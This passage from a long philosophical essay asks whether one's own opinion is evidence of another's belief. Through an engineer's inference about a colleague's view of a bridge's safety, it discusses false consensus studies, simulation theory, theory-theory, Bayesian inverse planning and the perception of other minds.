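Dawes and Hoch show that some projection is rational, but this doesn't mean that people project the right amount or for the right reasons. To find out whether they do, Krueger and Clement looked at many questions at once. Someone who generalises from himself to the right degree will overestimate the popularity of some of his views and underestimate that of others. Someone who generalises too much will tend to overestimate the popularity of the views he holds and underestimate that of the views he rejects, a pattern they called the "truly false consensus effect". Testing for it avoids a weakness of earlier tests, which compared groups' estimates on a single question, so that any difference meant at least one group was wrong.

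In their first experiment, 122 students at Brown University answered 40 items from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and estimated what percentage of people would agree with each. The experimenters warned some students about the bias, showed others the true percentage after each estimate, did both for a third group and neither for a fourth. The correlation between agreeing with a statement and overestimating its popularity averaged 0.16, so the students projected too much. Neither the warning nor the feedback reduced the correlation.

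The same experiment also supports Dawes. The students' estimates were only slightly accurate, with an average correlation of 0.07 between estimated and true percentages. When Krueger and Clement controlled for the students' own answers, the correlation fell to roughly zero, so the slight accuracy came from projecting. But typical students should have projected more than unusual ones, and the experiment found no relation between how well a student's answers matched the population's and how much he projected. Ravi's confidence that other engineers see things as he does may likewise be unrelated to whether they do.

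The second experiment compared the weight people give their own answer with the weight they give someone else's. Ninety-seven students said whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated how many people would agree. They then learned the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random from a database, and guessed that student's estimate. They expected the other student to project about as much as they did. Finally, they estimated again how many people would agree. These second estimates differed by 21 points depending on the students' own answers, and by less than 10 points depending on the other student's answer.

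The clearest comparison is between students who disagreed with their counterpart. Each knew of one person who agreed with the statement and one who did not, so their estimates should not have depended on which of the two they were. But students who agreed with the statement estimated agreement at 59 per cent on average, compared with 47 per cent among those who disagreed.

In the third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated what percentage of Stanford students had agreed to wear the board. They revised their estimates after hearing about one randomly met participant, then 3, then 20, all of whom had agreed. At the start, students who would have worn the board themselves gave estimates about 20 percentage points higher than students who would not. After they had heard about all 20 participants, the gap was still 15 points. By the rule above, one answer more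 or less in a sample of 20 should change the estimate by about 4.5 points.

The students' first gap, 20 points, was not too large. If nothing is known about the population, the rule allows a gap of 33 points, and most of the gaps that Ross and colleagues found are also below that. The students went wrong when they learned about other people and did not reduce the weight they gave their own opinions. By this standard, Ravi can fairly safely rely on his own opinion when it is all he has, but he is more likely to go wrong after hearing from 20 colleagues.

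Students underrate other samples too. Another 97 students drew imaginary chips from an urn. After 20 blue chips in a row, they estimated that 84 per cent of the chips were blue, while the rule gives 95 per cent. After the first chip, three quarters of them had kept their estimate at 50 per cent. So part of what looks like self-importance is a general reluctance to learn from small samples. But the students in the sandwich-board condition were further from the rule. Even those who would have worn the board estimated only 67 per cent after hearing of 20 people who had all agreed.

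These gaps may reflect more than the weight people give to their own answer. Someone who would wear a sandwich board probably has friends who would too, and those friends are also evidence of what others would do. Krueger and Clement acknowledge that most research on the effect is correlational and does not prove that people's own choices cause their estimates.

### Later findings

Later researchers disagree about whether people still give their own case too much weight when they have good information about others. Proto and Sgroi (2011), in *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, report that Engelmann and Strobel (2001) told subjects what others had chosen and found that they used the information correctly, without giving extra weight to their own choices. Proto and Sgroi tested 154 students at the University of Warwick and offered a £5 bonus if a randomly picked answer came within 10 per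 cent of the truth. They found the bias even for height and weight. Tall students overestimated how many tall students there were, although they had seen other students throughout their time at the university.

The two results are compatible if people make better use of a list of other people's choices than of what they pick up over years of ordinary life. Proto and Sgroi point out that people often meet others who resemble them. People can reasonably use their friends as evidence, but they are mistaken if they treat them as independent draws from the whole population. If Ravi's 20 engineers all trained under the same person, they may provide little more evidence than one would.

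Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, suggest that the false consensus effect is partly a product of how researchers ask the question. They had 104 people estimate how common ten characteristics were, both among the people they met and in the United States. Differences between groups' national estimates closely followed differences between their social circles. Changing the form of the question could also reverse the effect. Their explanation is that people estimate by recalling acquaintances of the kind the question mentions, and usually miss some.

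Suppose half of everybody's acquaintances smoke, and people recall only 80 per cent of the acquaintances they try to think of. Smokers asked what share of people smoke will say 40 per cent. Non-smokers asked what share do not smoke will also say 40 per cent, which implies that 60 per cent smoke. Smokers then appear to underestimate how common smoking is, although nobody has given their own behaviour extra weight. The question formats used in most studies tend to produce the usual false consensus effect instead, provided that people know more people like themselves. Galesic and colleagues do not claim that this explains the whole effect, and it would not explain why Krueger and Clement's students gave a stranger's answer less than half the weight of their own.

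People tend to favour their own estimates even when they can compare them with someone else's. In two studies of pairs estimating how common a view was, Liberman and colleagues (2011) found that people thought their own estimates more objective than their partner's and gave the partner's too little weight, especially when the two disagreed on the issue itself. This bias shrank when they had to assess each other's objectivity first or agree on a joint estimate. Agreeing on a joint estimate also improved accuracy, and most of that gain lasted when they went back to estimating alone.

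More recent studies have mostly been about politics. Zubrod and colleagues describe work by Furnas and LaPira (2024) in which lobbyists' and journalists' ideas of public opinion reflected their own views. They also describe a 2025 study by Steiner and colleagues, which found that people who overestimate how many others share their political preferences are more likely to hold populist attitudes and distrust political elites. Professional contact with public opinion evidently does not eliminate the effect, but these findings leave open how much weight people should give their own opinion as evidence of what others think.

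### From a group to one person

In 2004 the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec put the sample-of-one inference to practical use with a method he called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards honest answers to questions whose true answers nobody can check. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how common each opinion will be. An opinion scores highly if it turns out more common than people on average predicted. Suppose Ravi and his colleagues all start from the uniform assumption. Since Ravi thinks the bridge is unsafe, he expects 2/3 of them to agree. He also expects that those 2/3 will predict 2/3 and the rest will predict 1/3, for an average of 5/9. He therefore expects "unsafe" to be more common than people predict, so he does best by saying what he thinks. Prelec's formula uses logarithms and also rewards accurate predictions. He proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone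 else is honest, provided that the group is large enough, its members share a starting assumption, and their opinions affect their expectations in this way.

Even in this method, the inference from one's own opinion concerns the group. Prelec learns what any one person thinks by asking.

If Ravi has no other information about Lena, he can apply his estimate of the group to her, but he will still be quite uncertain about what she thinks. Suppose that, as in the firm that hires from everywhere, half of all engineers write cautious reports about every bridge and the other half write them only about bridges they think unsafe. If Ravi starts from the 20 engineers' opinions, Lena's cautious report raises the probability that she thinks the bridge unsafe from 32 to 48 per cent. If he counts his own opinion as well, the result is 52 per cent, which is still close to even odds.

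A higher figure would not turn the estimate into knowledge. Suppose Ravi learns that 95 of the 100 engineers who have read the file think the bridge unsafe, and that Lena is one of the 100. He has good reason to bet that she agrees with him, but he has the same reason to bet that each of the five dissenters does. Someone with one of the thousand tickets in a lottery has even better grounds for thinking that he will lose, but many philosophers deny that he knows it before the draw. The figure of 95 per cent also fails Nozick's sensitivity condition, as Ravi's record of past agreement with Lena did. To know what she thinks, he needs evidence that would probably have been different if she had thought the bridge sound, but his own opinion would have been the same either way.

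## Putting oneself in the other person's position

Ravi would have thought the bridge unsafe whatever Lena thought. But if he asks what he would conclude in her position, the answer also depends on her position. He can leave out the photographs of the corroded bearing, which she has not seen, and work through the rest of the file as if it were all he had. He may find that he would call the bridge sound, as he did a month ago, before he saw the photographs. According to simulation theory, people typically work out what others think in roughly this way. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal launched the modern theory in separate papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon became one of its main defenders.

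The chief rival of simulation theory is theory-theory, the view that people apply a body of general knowledge about minds. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two to ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer could calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or build a model and test it. Simulationists think that people don't need to build a model of another person's mind, because their own is similar enough to use as one.

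### The procedure

A chess player who imagines being her opponent reaches a decision and attributes it to the opponent. She does not act on that decision herself, because she has run her decision-making "offline", without its usual effect on her actions.

The same procedure works for beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. Someone who imagines holding both beliefs will conclude, in imagination, that Fido enjoys watching television, and can then attribute this conclusion to Tom without accepting it.

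In these examples the person already knows some of what the target thinks, but Ravi has only a report and a rough idea of what was in Lena's file. In *Simulation Theory*, Spaulding distinguishes retrodictive simulation, which infers the mental states that could have caused a behaviour, from projective simulation, which uses those states to predict what the target will do. She imagines a student who arrives late, sees a guest lecturer and leaves. Spaulding puts herself in the student's place and considers why she left. The student might have thought that she had the wrong room, or that a guest lecturer was not worth her time. Spaulding decides that she would have thought she had the wrong room, so she attributes that belief to the student. She then imagines what she would do next if she believed it, and predicts that the student will check the syllabus and come back.

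Ravi can likewise start from the report and ask what he would have to think to write it, or start from the file and ask what he would conclude from it.

On Spaulding's account, a person who is simulating runs his own reasoning on stand-ins for the target's mental states. Not everyone who uses his own reasoning to predict someone else's is doing this. Spaulding borrows an example from William Ramsey, in which a baseball fan sees that a runner has strayed too far from first base and that the pitcher has noticed. The fan predicts that the pitcher will throw to first. His thinking resembles the pitcher's, but he has only used his eyes and his knowledge of baseball to work out the situation, as he normally would. Similarly, Ravi is not simulating Lena when he reasons that the bridge is plainly unsafe and that she has seen the evidence. He starts to simulate her only when he reasons from the information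 she has.

### Whether there is an inference from me to you

Goldman divides the procedure into three stages. In the Fido example, the person first imagines having Tom's beliefs and arrives at a further, imagined belief. He then notices this state by introspection and classifies it as a belief. Finally, he judges that Tom has the same belief, and only this judgement is the attribution. On this account, Ravi infers something about Lena from his own case, but he starts from what he would believe in her position, not what he does believe.

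Gordon thinks that people can simulate without any such inference. Someone simulating a certain Mr Tees can imagine being him, much as an actor becomes a character, instead of imagining himself in Mr Tees's situation and then transferring the result. Within the imagining, "I" refers to Mr Tees. To find out what Mr Tees believes, the simulator uses what Gordon calls the ascent routine. The idea comes from Gareth Evans, who pointed out that people find out whether they believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield by considering whether it is bigger, not by looking inward. In the same way, a person who is imagining being Mr Tees asks whether something is so and learns from his answer what Mr Tees believes.

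Peter Carruthers objects to both accounts. Goldman thinks people need introspection to attribute states to others. If so, some people should still be able to introspect but no longer be able to read other minds, and Carruthers argues that there are no such cases. He also argues that Gordon's ascent routine seems to work only for beliefs, since no similar question about the world would tell people what they intend or fear. The second objection matters less here, because Ravi's claim is about a belief.

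The dispute matters less to Ravi than it may seem to. If Goldman is right, Ravi infers "she concludes this" from "I would conclude this", and we can ask what supports that step. If Gordon is right, there is no such step, but we can still ask whether the person Ravi imagines being is enough like Lena. On either account, he will get the wrong answer if she has different evidence or weighs it differently.

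Goldman treats simulation as a hypothesis for psychologists and neuroscientists to test, while Heal thinks philosophical argument alone can show that it must have a substantial role in understanding other people. Unlike Goldman, she limits it to thoughts that are connected by reasons. Someone who knows that a friend wants sushi, and that she believes she can order it from a particular restaurant, can work out by simulation that she will decide to call. He cannot use simulation to predict what a drug will do to her mind, because that requires information about the drug's effects. So Ravi may be able to simulate how Lena got from the load figures to a verdict, but if a migraine made her misread a column of figures, he could not reproduce the mistake by careful reasoning.

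### Projecting onto and projecting into

In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon distinguishes two senses of "projection". Projecting onto someone means imposing one's own view on them. Projecting into someone's perspective means moving, in imagination, to a view that one does not currently hold. Ravi projects onto Lena when he assumes that she agrees with him. Gordon thinks that simulation starts as projection onto the other person and, if it goes well, ends as projection into their perspective. In between, people correct their first assumption, for example when the other person does something unexpected.

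Gordon considers three options for what to do with one's own beliefs and desires when interpreting someone else. He illustrates them with the example of a person who has a puddle in his path. An onlooker expects the person to step around it and, when he does, takes the puddle to be his reason.

- **Suspend all.** The onlooker sets aside all his own beliefs and desires and starts from nothing. He then cannot use even the fact that there is a puddle or the wish to stay dry, although it is usually a good bet that other people share both.
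- **Keep all.** The onlooker explains everything by his own beliefs and desires. He then cannot make sense of anyone who differs from him.
- **Modify as needed.** The onlooker keeps his own beliefs and desires as a starting point, and removes or changes them when he has reason to.

Gordon dismisses the first two options and accepts the third. Suppose a man looking at his phone walks into the puddle. The onlooker can explain this by "decoupling" the puddle, which means leaving it out when he reconstructs the man's plans. In that reconstruction, the man does what anyone would do on a dry path. Ravi would have to decouple the photographs in the same way.

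Gordon's third option also explains why he sees no need for an inference from self to other. He thinks the brain saves effort by registering that there is a puddle, without separate labels for who believes it. He compares this to video compression, which stores only the changes between frames because successive frames are nearly the same. One's own beliefs carry over to the other person by default. People also prefer to explain actions by facts. They say that someone stepped aside "because there was a puddle", and "because he thought there was a puddle" suggests that something is wrong with the simpler explanation. If so, Ravi may project his belief onto Lena without ever thinking about her beliefs. He may just think that she recommended a lower weight limit because the bridge is unsafe.

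Starting from one's own view makes sense among people who share surroundings and experience. Gordon points out that until recently nearly all human encounters were of this kind, so people seldom needed to make large corrections. But the third option works only if the person notices that a correction is needed. The man with the phone gets wet, which signals the need for one. Lena's report gives Ravi no such signal, because a cautious report is what he would expect from someone who had seen the photographs. Gordon adds that people learn to adjust in advance for what others are in a position to know and for what particular individuals are like. That would help Ravi if he stopped to ask what was in her file. But Gordon also warns that bias, as well as evidence, can shape people's expectations of particular individuals.

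### Keeping one's own beliefs out

Simulationists use the term "quarantine" for keeping one's own beliefs out of a simulation because the target does not share them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wonders how an acquaintance will vote. When he imagines himself in the voting booth, one candidate seems obviously better to him. Then he recalls things the acquaintance has said and tries to think as such a person would, which requires holding back his own preferences. He finds that he might choose the other candidate.

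Goldman uses the difficulty of quarantine to explain egocentric errors. A person's own beliefs remain active while he simulates someone else, and they tend to affect the result unless he makes an effort to inhibit them. When he doesn't inhibit them enough, he attributes to the other person what he himself would think in that situation. A standard example is the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what one knows. Shaun Gallagher objected that a person who projects the result of his own simulation onto someone else understands only himself in the other's situation. Simulationists reply that this often happens, and that it supports their theory, which predicts it. That is a fair reply if the question is how people form attributions, but it gives Ravi no reason to trust the attributions he makes.

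Some people almost completely fail to quarantine their own beliefs when judging what someone else believes. *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think* (Saxe, 2009) describes one such patient, WBA, who had damage to the left frontal part of his brain. Dana Samson and colleagues gave him stories in which someone moves an object without another character knowing. WBA had trouble saying where that character thought the object was when he knew its real location, but he could attribute a false belief without difficulty when he did not.

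A later test showed WBA's difficulty more clearly. A neighbour watches through a window as someone puts a passport in a pizza box. While the neighbour is away, the person replaces the passport with scissors. The neighbour comes back and looks at the closed box. WBA nearly always said that the neighbour thought it contained scissors, as WBA himself knew it did. Another patient, PF, who had damage near the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes, mostly answered pizza, based on the type of box. WBA evidently understood that people can have false beliefs, but he could not set his own knowledge aside. He also failed tests of inhibition that did not involve other minds.

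His case shows that people often need to hold back their own beliefs, but theory-theorists can accept that too. Saxe pointed out that both patients could correctly say what was in the box, so neither damaged region was necessary for forming a belief about it. Simulation theory predicts that people attribute beliefs to others by reusing the mechanisms that form their own. She argued that neuroscientists had found no evidence of this, although they had good evidence that people reuse some of the mechanisms behind their own movements and basic emotions when they watch other people.

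If people adopt others' beliefs in imagination, those beliefs might also influence how they themselves act. A rival account holds that people merely represent that the other person has a certain belief and keep it separate from their own view of the world, in which case it should not influence their actions. Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025) tested this with a sandbox in *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*. A participant and a second person watched someone bury an object. The participant then saw the object being moved, sometimes with the second person watching and sometimes not, and finally searched for it.

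In the first two studies, participants' searches were biased towards the object's original place when the second person wrongly thought it was still there, but not when both people knew where it was. Simulation theory predicts this result, but the result is also compatible with a third account, in which participants keep the other person's belief separate but use it to predict where he will search, and this prediction interferes with their own movements. For the third study, the researchers recruited more participants and hid the object's new location from them, because they suspected that knowing the true location had weakened the effect. They expected a clearer result but found no bias.

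Samuel and colleagues concluded that the results as a whole fit separate representation better. The evidence is not very strong, because two studies found the effect and the larger one did not. Samuel and colleagues also acknowledge that finding no influence would not directly support separate representation. But such a finding does make it harder to argue that people ordinarily take on each other's beliefs as if they were their own. The outcome matters little for Ravi, because on either account he has to keep the photographs out of what he attributes to Lena.

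### Whether imagining justifies the attribution

Simulation theorists have mostly tried to explain how people arrive at attributions, leaving open whether those attributions amount to knowledge. Deonna and Nanay, in *Simulation vs. Theory-Theory*, argue that the question of justification is already part of the debate. On their definition, a person simulates someone only if he imagines being in that person's situation and, because of this, attributes a mental state to them. His imagining is his reason for the attribution, which raises the question of how imagining can be a reason for anything.

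One answer, called pure simulation, is that imagining oneself in another person's position can by itself be a reason for a belief about what that person thinks. On this view, it is like perception, which for a reliabilist can justify beliefs even in someone who has no theory of how sight works. Imagination in general is not reliable, and a person who imagines what his future grandchild will look like will probably get it wrong. But imagining being in someone else's situation may reliably indicate what that person thinks if the two minds are similar enough, even if the person imagining doesn't know that they are.

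The other answer, the hybrid account, is that imagining gives a person a reason only with the help of a psychological theory. He does not have to go through the theory consciously, but he must have some general grasp of the connection between what he imagines in such cases and what other people think.

This continues an older argument about whether simulation is really a use of theory. Daniel Dennett pointed out that if he imagines being a suspension bridge in the wind, what he imagines will depend on what he knows about physics, and he asked why imagining being another person should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person is relevantly similar to other people but not to a bridge, so he can imagine another person's situation and see how his own mind responds. Frank Jackson answered in 1999 that anyone who does this must be assuming that people are psychologically similar,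 which is a piece of theory. One reply is that simulation can succeed because people are similar, without anyone assuming it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, with no knowledge of chemistry involved. This may be right about how simulation works, but Ravi also claims to know something, and the comparison with salt does not address that claim.

Deonna and Nanay do not choose between the two answers. They argue that the choice depends partly on one's general view of justification, because anyone who accepts pure simulation is committed to some form of reliabilism.

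Suppose, then, that reliabilism is true, and that Ravi and Lena would reach the same verdict on 95 out of 100 bridges if they had the same files. Their minds seem similar enough. But suppose also that on 20 of those bridges Ravi has seen something alarming that Lena has not. He would have called all 20 sound from the shared file alone, but he is bad at quarantining what only he knows, so when he simulates her he always gets "unsafe". If their rate of disagreement is the same for both groups of bridges, he will be right about 76 of the other 80 and only 1 of these 20. His simulations are right 77 per cent of the time overall, but only 5 per cent when he has seen something that she has not. Reliabilists disagree about how narrowly to describe the process that produced a belief. Since this bridge is one of the 20, the lower figure seems the relevant one, and on that figure Ravi is not justified.

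So having similar minds is not enough for an accurate simulation. As Deonna and Nanay note, a person can only imagine being in what he takes to be the other's situation, so Ravi must also get that situation right. If he does, and leaves out the photographs, his simulation will count against his claim, because without them he thought the bridge was sound.

On the hybrid account, Ravi also needs a general belief, for example that engineers with the same training and the same file usually reach the same verdict. Anyone who relies on such a belief has a reason to check whether Lena had the same file, which is an advantage. The account would also satisfy internalists, since Ravi could say why his imagining is a guide to her opinion. However, he would need evidence for the general belief. He would have to find out how often engineers agree, as he did when he reasoned from his own opinion to theirs,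 because he cannot get this evidence by imagining more vividly.

We need such information even more clearly when we work back from the report to the belief behind it. Spaulding points out that indefinitely many combinations of beliefs and desires could explain the same behaviour, and that we cannot choose between them, or know when to stop looking, by simulation alone. Ravi can imagine writing a cautious report about a bridge he thinks is sound just as easily as about one he thinks is unsafe. Spaulding concludes that we can learn what a person might be thinking through simulation, but that we also need theoretical knowledge to know what the person actually thinks. She says most simulation theorists now accept a hybrid view for this reason.

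Even so, if something in the file would have led both engineers to call the bridge sound, a careful simulation would have shown this, while Ravi's own opinion could not. But if Lena thinks the bridge is sound only because she tolerates more risk than he does, his simulation will miss this unless he already knows that about her.

### The argument from error

Failed quarantine can explain only the mistakes in which people attribute something of their own to someone else. *Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) argues that people also make other mistakes, which they would not make if they were using their own minds as models. Saxe first compares this to a physics problem in which people have to say where an inner tube will go after it leaves a spiral waterslide, and many wrongly draw a curved path. Someone who tested a scale model might also make mistakes, but those mistakes would be scattered around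 the right answer. If people's mistakes all go in one direction and match a false idea about how things move, the people are probably relying on that idea.

Her clearest psychological example is an experiment by Ted Ruffman. A child and an adult sit in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Both see a bead go from the round dish into a bag, but only the child knows that it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks the bead is, the child should answer that the adult doesn't know, or thinks it is red or green. Most of the children said that the adult thought it was red, and none said yellow. A child who simulated the adult well would have recognised that the adult did not know, while one who simulated the adult but failed to quarantine their own knowledge would have said green. The children seem instead to have followed a rule that someone who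 does not know a thing must be wrong about it.

Adults have inaccurate ideas about minds too. Saxe thinks Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience and Solomon Asch's on conformity became famous because people expect others to be more rational than they are. But people can also be too cynical. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. They took about as much responsibility for bad events as for good ones, but expected their spouse to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who did not know the couples expected an even stronger bias.

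Simulationists reply that such errors come from wrong inputs to the simulation. A person never has exactly the same information or point of view as the one he is simulating, so he can reason just as the other would and still get the wrong answer. Saxe accepts this explanation for the curse of knowledge, where people fail to set aside something they know. She does not think it explains the errors about the beads, because simulationists would also have to explain why the children's inputs were wrong in exactly this way. They could say that people use their beliefs about minds to choose the inputs, but that is again a hybrid view and loses the simplicity that made simulation attractive.

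The reply from inputs is more convincing for Milgram's results, since an imagined experimenter may not exert the pressure that a real one does. The argument from error shows at most that people do not rely on simulation alone. Stich and Nichols, who first used it against simulation theory, later withdrew part of it. They observed that people make more errors when predicting biased decisions or perceptual illusions than when predicting ordinary inductive inferences, and suggested that accurate mindreading probably depends on simulation and inaccurate mindreading does not. Saxe disagrees, arguing that people keep using rough theories precisely when those theories usually give accurate results. If Stich and Nichols are right, simulation is best suited to the kind of attribution Ravi is attempting, since he wants to know what an engineer would infer from a file.

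He could still make the children's mistake. Once he remembers that Lena has not seen the photographs, he may conclude that she must wrongly believe the bridge is sound. But she may also think it is unsound, perhaps because of load figures that worried her more than they worried him, or she may not have made up her mind.

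## Explaining, seeing and being told: evidence about the other person

To find out what Lena thinks, Ravi needs evidence that depends on her actual opinion, and imagining her position more carefully cannot provide it. She may do something that is hard to explain unless she holds a particular view, her opinion may show in her face, or she may tell him. Many philosophers hold that knowledge of other minds comes from such evidence, and that a person's own case adds little or nothing to it.

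### Applying a theory of minds

Theory-theory, the chief rival of simulation theory, goes back to Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested in 1956 that people understand minds through a "folk" theory they pick up from their culture, not by looking inward. David Lewis thought this theory was implicit in platitudes about how mental states connect with one another, with perception and with action. One such platitude might be that people who think something is dangerous keep their children away from it. For Lewis, a belief is whatever state has the connections the platitudes describe. Someone who learned what belief is from these platitudes would not have learned it from her own case, so Malcolm's complaint against Mill would not apply to her.

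The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the deliberate use of such a theory with Paul Grice's account of how hearers work out what a speaker implies. Ravi could apply it to the report as follows. Lena recommended a lower weight limit. She would not have done so unless she thought the bridge was unsafe. She knows that her readers can work this out, and she has done nothing to stop them, so she must at least be willing for them to conclude this. The conclusion depends on the second step, which relies on a generalisation about engineers and fails if Lena's firm recommends a lower limit for every bridge over fifty years old.

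People usually do not reason so explicitly, and many theory-theorists think people apply the theory unconsciously. Theory-theorists disagree about where the theory comes from. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff argue that children develop it much as scientists do, by making predictions and replacing the theory when too much evidence counts against it. Others, including Jerry Fodor and Alan Leslie, think it belongs to an innate mechanism that matures in early childhood. The theory's origin matters for justification. If Ravi has been testing his theory of minds against other people's behaviour since he was two, he has evidence for it, even if he could not recite any. An innate mechanism might be just as accurate, which would satisfy a reliabilist, but an internalist would ask what reason Ravi has to trust it.

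A theory can also be false. Eliminative materialists predict that science will discard some or all of folk psychology, as it discarded witches and phlogiston. If they are right about belief, Ravi's claim is false whatever Lena wrote, because nobody believes anything. Less radically, some parts of the theory may be wrong. The children in Ruffman's bead experiment seem to have reached the wrong answer by applying a general rule about people who lack information.

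### Belief as the best explanation

Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that people have the same kind of reason to believe in other minds as scientists have to believe in electrons. Nobody observes either, but both explain what people do observe better than the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three alternatives that he considered and found implausible:

- God moves other people about like puppets.
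- Pargetter is the only person whose behaviour has mental causes.
- Other people have mental states, but of an entirely different nature from his.

Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. Unlike Mill, Pargetter does not generalise from a single case or need the other person to resemble him. So he can also use the argument to attribute minds to animals and to people who think or behave very differently from most others.

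Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor had defended this kind of reasoning in 1965 against followers of Wittgenstein, who thought there were only two ways to tell from behaviour that someone is in pain. Either the behaviour is a criterion of pain, meaning that its connection with pain is part of how people use the word "pain", or somebody can show that the two are correlated. Chihara and Fodor replied that a whole system of explanations can also justify the inference, if it is simple and plausible and predicts well. Physicists rely on such a system when they detect particles they cannot observe directly. Chihara and Fodor agreed with their opponents that children do not learn about mental states by introspection, but thought that children who learn to talk about thoughts and feelings are also learning to explain behaviour by them.

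If they are right, Ravi does not first need to establish a correlation between Lena's cautious reports and her opinions. He can ask which account of her opinions best fits everything he knows she has done, including the report, her emails about the bridge and the route she takes home.

However, he has to rule out different alternatives from Pargetter's. The idea that Lena thinks the bridge is sound and always writes cautiously is much harder to dismiss than the idea that God moves her like a puppet. The best of several explanations may also be improbable. Suppose Ravi thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Lena writes this way because she thinks the bridge is unsafe, a 30 per cent chance that she does so from habit, and a 30 per cent chance that her client asked for caution. The first explanation is the best of the three, but on his estimates there is a 60 per cent chance that it is wrong.

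### Working back from actions

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe (the critic of simulation theory) and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this kind of reasoning into a computational model, which they call inverse planning. Planning starts from what someone wants and believes and works out what she should do. An observer has to go the other way, from what she does to what she wants and believes. The model does this with Bayes' rule:

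P(beliefs and desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires).

The last term is the probability the observer gave to a combination of beliefs and desires before seeing anything. The term before it is the probability of the actions if the person had that combination. The model calculates it by assuming that people usually, though not always, choose efficient ways of getting what they want, given what they believe.

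In one example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look at a second parking spot behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be in the second spot. The model gives the same result, because few other combinations of beliefs and desires would make the detour worthwhile. Its output closely matched people's judgements, although less closely for beliefs than for desires. The observers could see that there was no Mexican truck, so they were not attributing their own belief to the student.

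The same calculation works for Ravi. Suppose he is 90 per cent sure that Lena thinks the bridge is unsafe, and then learns that she drives her children over it every day. He estimates that the probability of her doing this is 0.05 if she thinks the bridge is unsafe and 0.8 if she thinks it is safe. The probability that she thinks it unsafe is now

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.045 / 0.125 = 0.36.

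A hypothetical group of 1,000 people in Lena's position shows why the probability falls so far. Of the 900 who think the bridge is unsafe, 45 drive their children over it. Of the 100 who think it is safe, 80 do. So only 45 of the 125 who drive their children over it think it is unsafe.

Ravi still thinks the bridge is unsafe, but he now thinks that Lena probably disagrees. He could not have reached this conclusion by merely projecting his own opinion onto her. Her driving gives him evidence that his own opinion could not, since she would probably have behaved differently if she had thought the bridge unsafe.

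His own opinion can still affect the result through the figure he starts with. If he starts from 52 per cent, the figure he reached earlier from her report, the other engineers' opinions and his own, the probability falls to 6 per cent. A colleague who thinks the bridge is sound might start from 10 per cent and end up below 1 per cent. All of them should lower their estimates, but a single piece of evidence does not bring them into agreement. Further evidence would bring them closer if it were of a different kind, since Ravi learns little from the two hundredth crossing that he did not learn from the first few.

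Ravi also has to decide which belief he is attributing to Lena before he does the calculation, because the result depends on what he takes "unsafe" to mean. Lena recommended a lower weight limit, and a family car may be well below it. If she thinks that the bridge is unsafe for heavy lorries, she has little reason not to drive her children across. If Ravi therefore raises the first probability from 0.05 to 0.4, the answer becomes 82 per cent, and her driving hardly counts against his claim.

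### Melnyk's objection

Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that ordinary people have too little evidence for the inference Pargetter described. They know broadly how others behave, but not what goes on inside them. Melnyk argued that this is not enough to justify belief in other minds unless people also draw on what they know from their own case. Scientists need nothing similar to justify their belief in electrons. He thought a complete answer would have to combine inference to the best explanation with at least one other approach.

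The objection is plausible as an answer to the thick problem. Someone who knew only how other bodies move could suppose that a mechanism without thoughts or feelings moves them. We take seriously the idea that other people have thoughts and feelings partly because each of us knows of one case, our own, in which thoughts and feelings cause a body's movements.

It has much less force against Ravi, who already accepts that Lena has beliefs and only wants to know which ones. He might still estimate the probabilities of 0.05 and 0.8 by asking himself whether he would drive his own children over a bridge he thought unsafe. But he could also get them by watching other parents or asking them, and a childless engineer who cannot drive could make the same estimates in that way. If Ravi does rely on what he would do, Sober's condition applies, so he needs some reason to think that he and Lena are alike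 in this respect.

Even then, he would not be using his own opinion of the bridge, just as he didn't use it when he reasoned from his own habits as a report writer. Melnyk may be right that people need their own case to be justified in believing in other minds at all, but that would not justify them in inferring that someone else believes a particular thing because they believe it themselves.

### Seeing what someone thinks

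People often say they can see that someone is angry, and some philosophers take this literally. John McDowell held that one can perceive in another person's face or behaviour that he is in pain, without having to infer it. An onlooker can be mistaken, because people sometimes pretend, but McDowell thought this does not weaken the onlooker's position when nobody is pretending. On his view, the behaviour either expresses pain or only seems to, and if it does express pain, someone who sees it for what it is knows that the other person is in pain.

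Dretske made a more modest claim in *Perception and other minds* (1973). He argued that philosophers had confused seeing someone's pain with seeing that he is in pain. Nobody can see another person's pain or anger, but Sally can see that Tom is angry as long as his angry look is a reliable sign of anger. People can likewise see that a man is wealthy without seeing his wealth, and that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. Quassim Cassam accepted Dretske's distinction but, like McDowell, thought that behaviour reveals mental states and is more than a reliable sign of them. Cassam concluded that people can know by perception that others think and feel, which Dretske thought they could only presuppose.

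Westfall argues in *Other Minds Are Neither Seen Nor Inferred* that mental states do not appear in visual experience, but that a visual experience can often justify attributing a mental state to someone without support from any other belief. If he is right, this would explain why people disagree about whether they can just see that a friend is enjoying herself. Those who find it obvious that they can have noticed that they do not infer her enjoyment, while those who find the idea absurd have noticed that enjoyment is not something they see.

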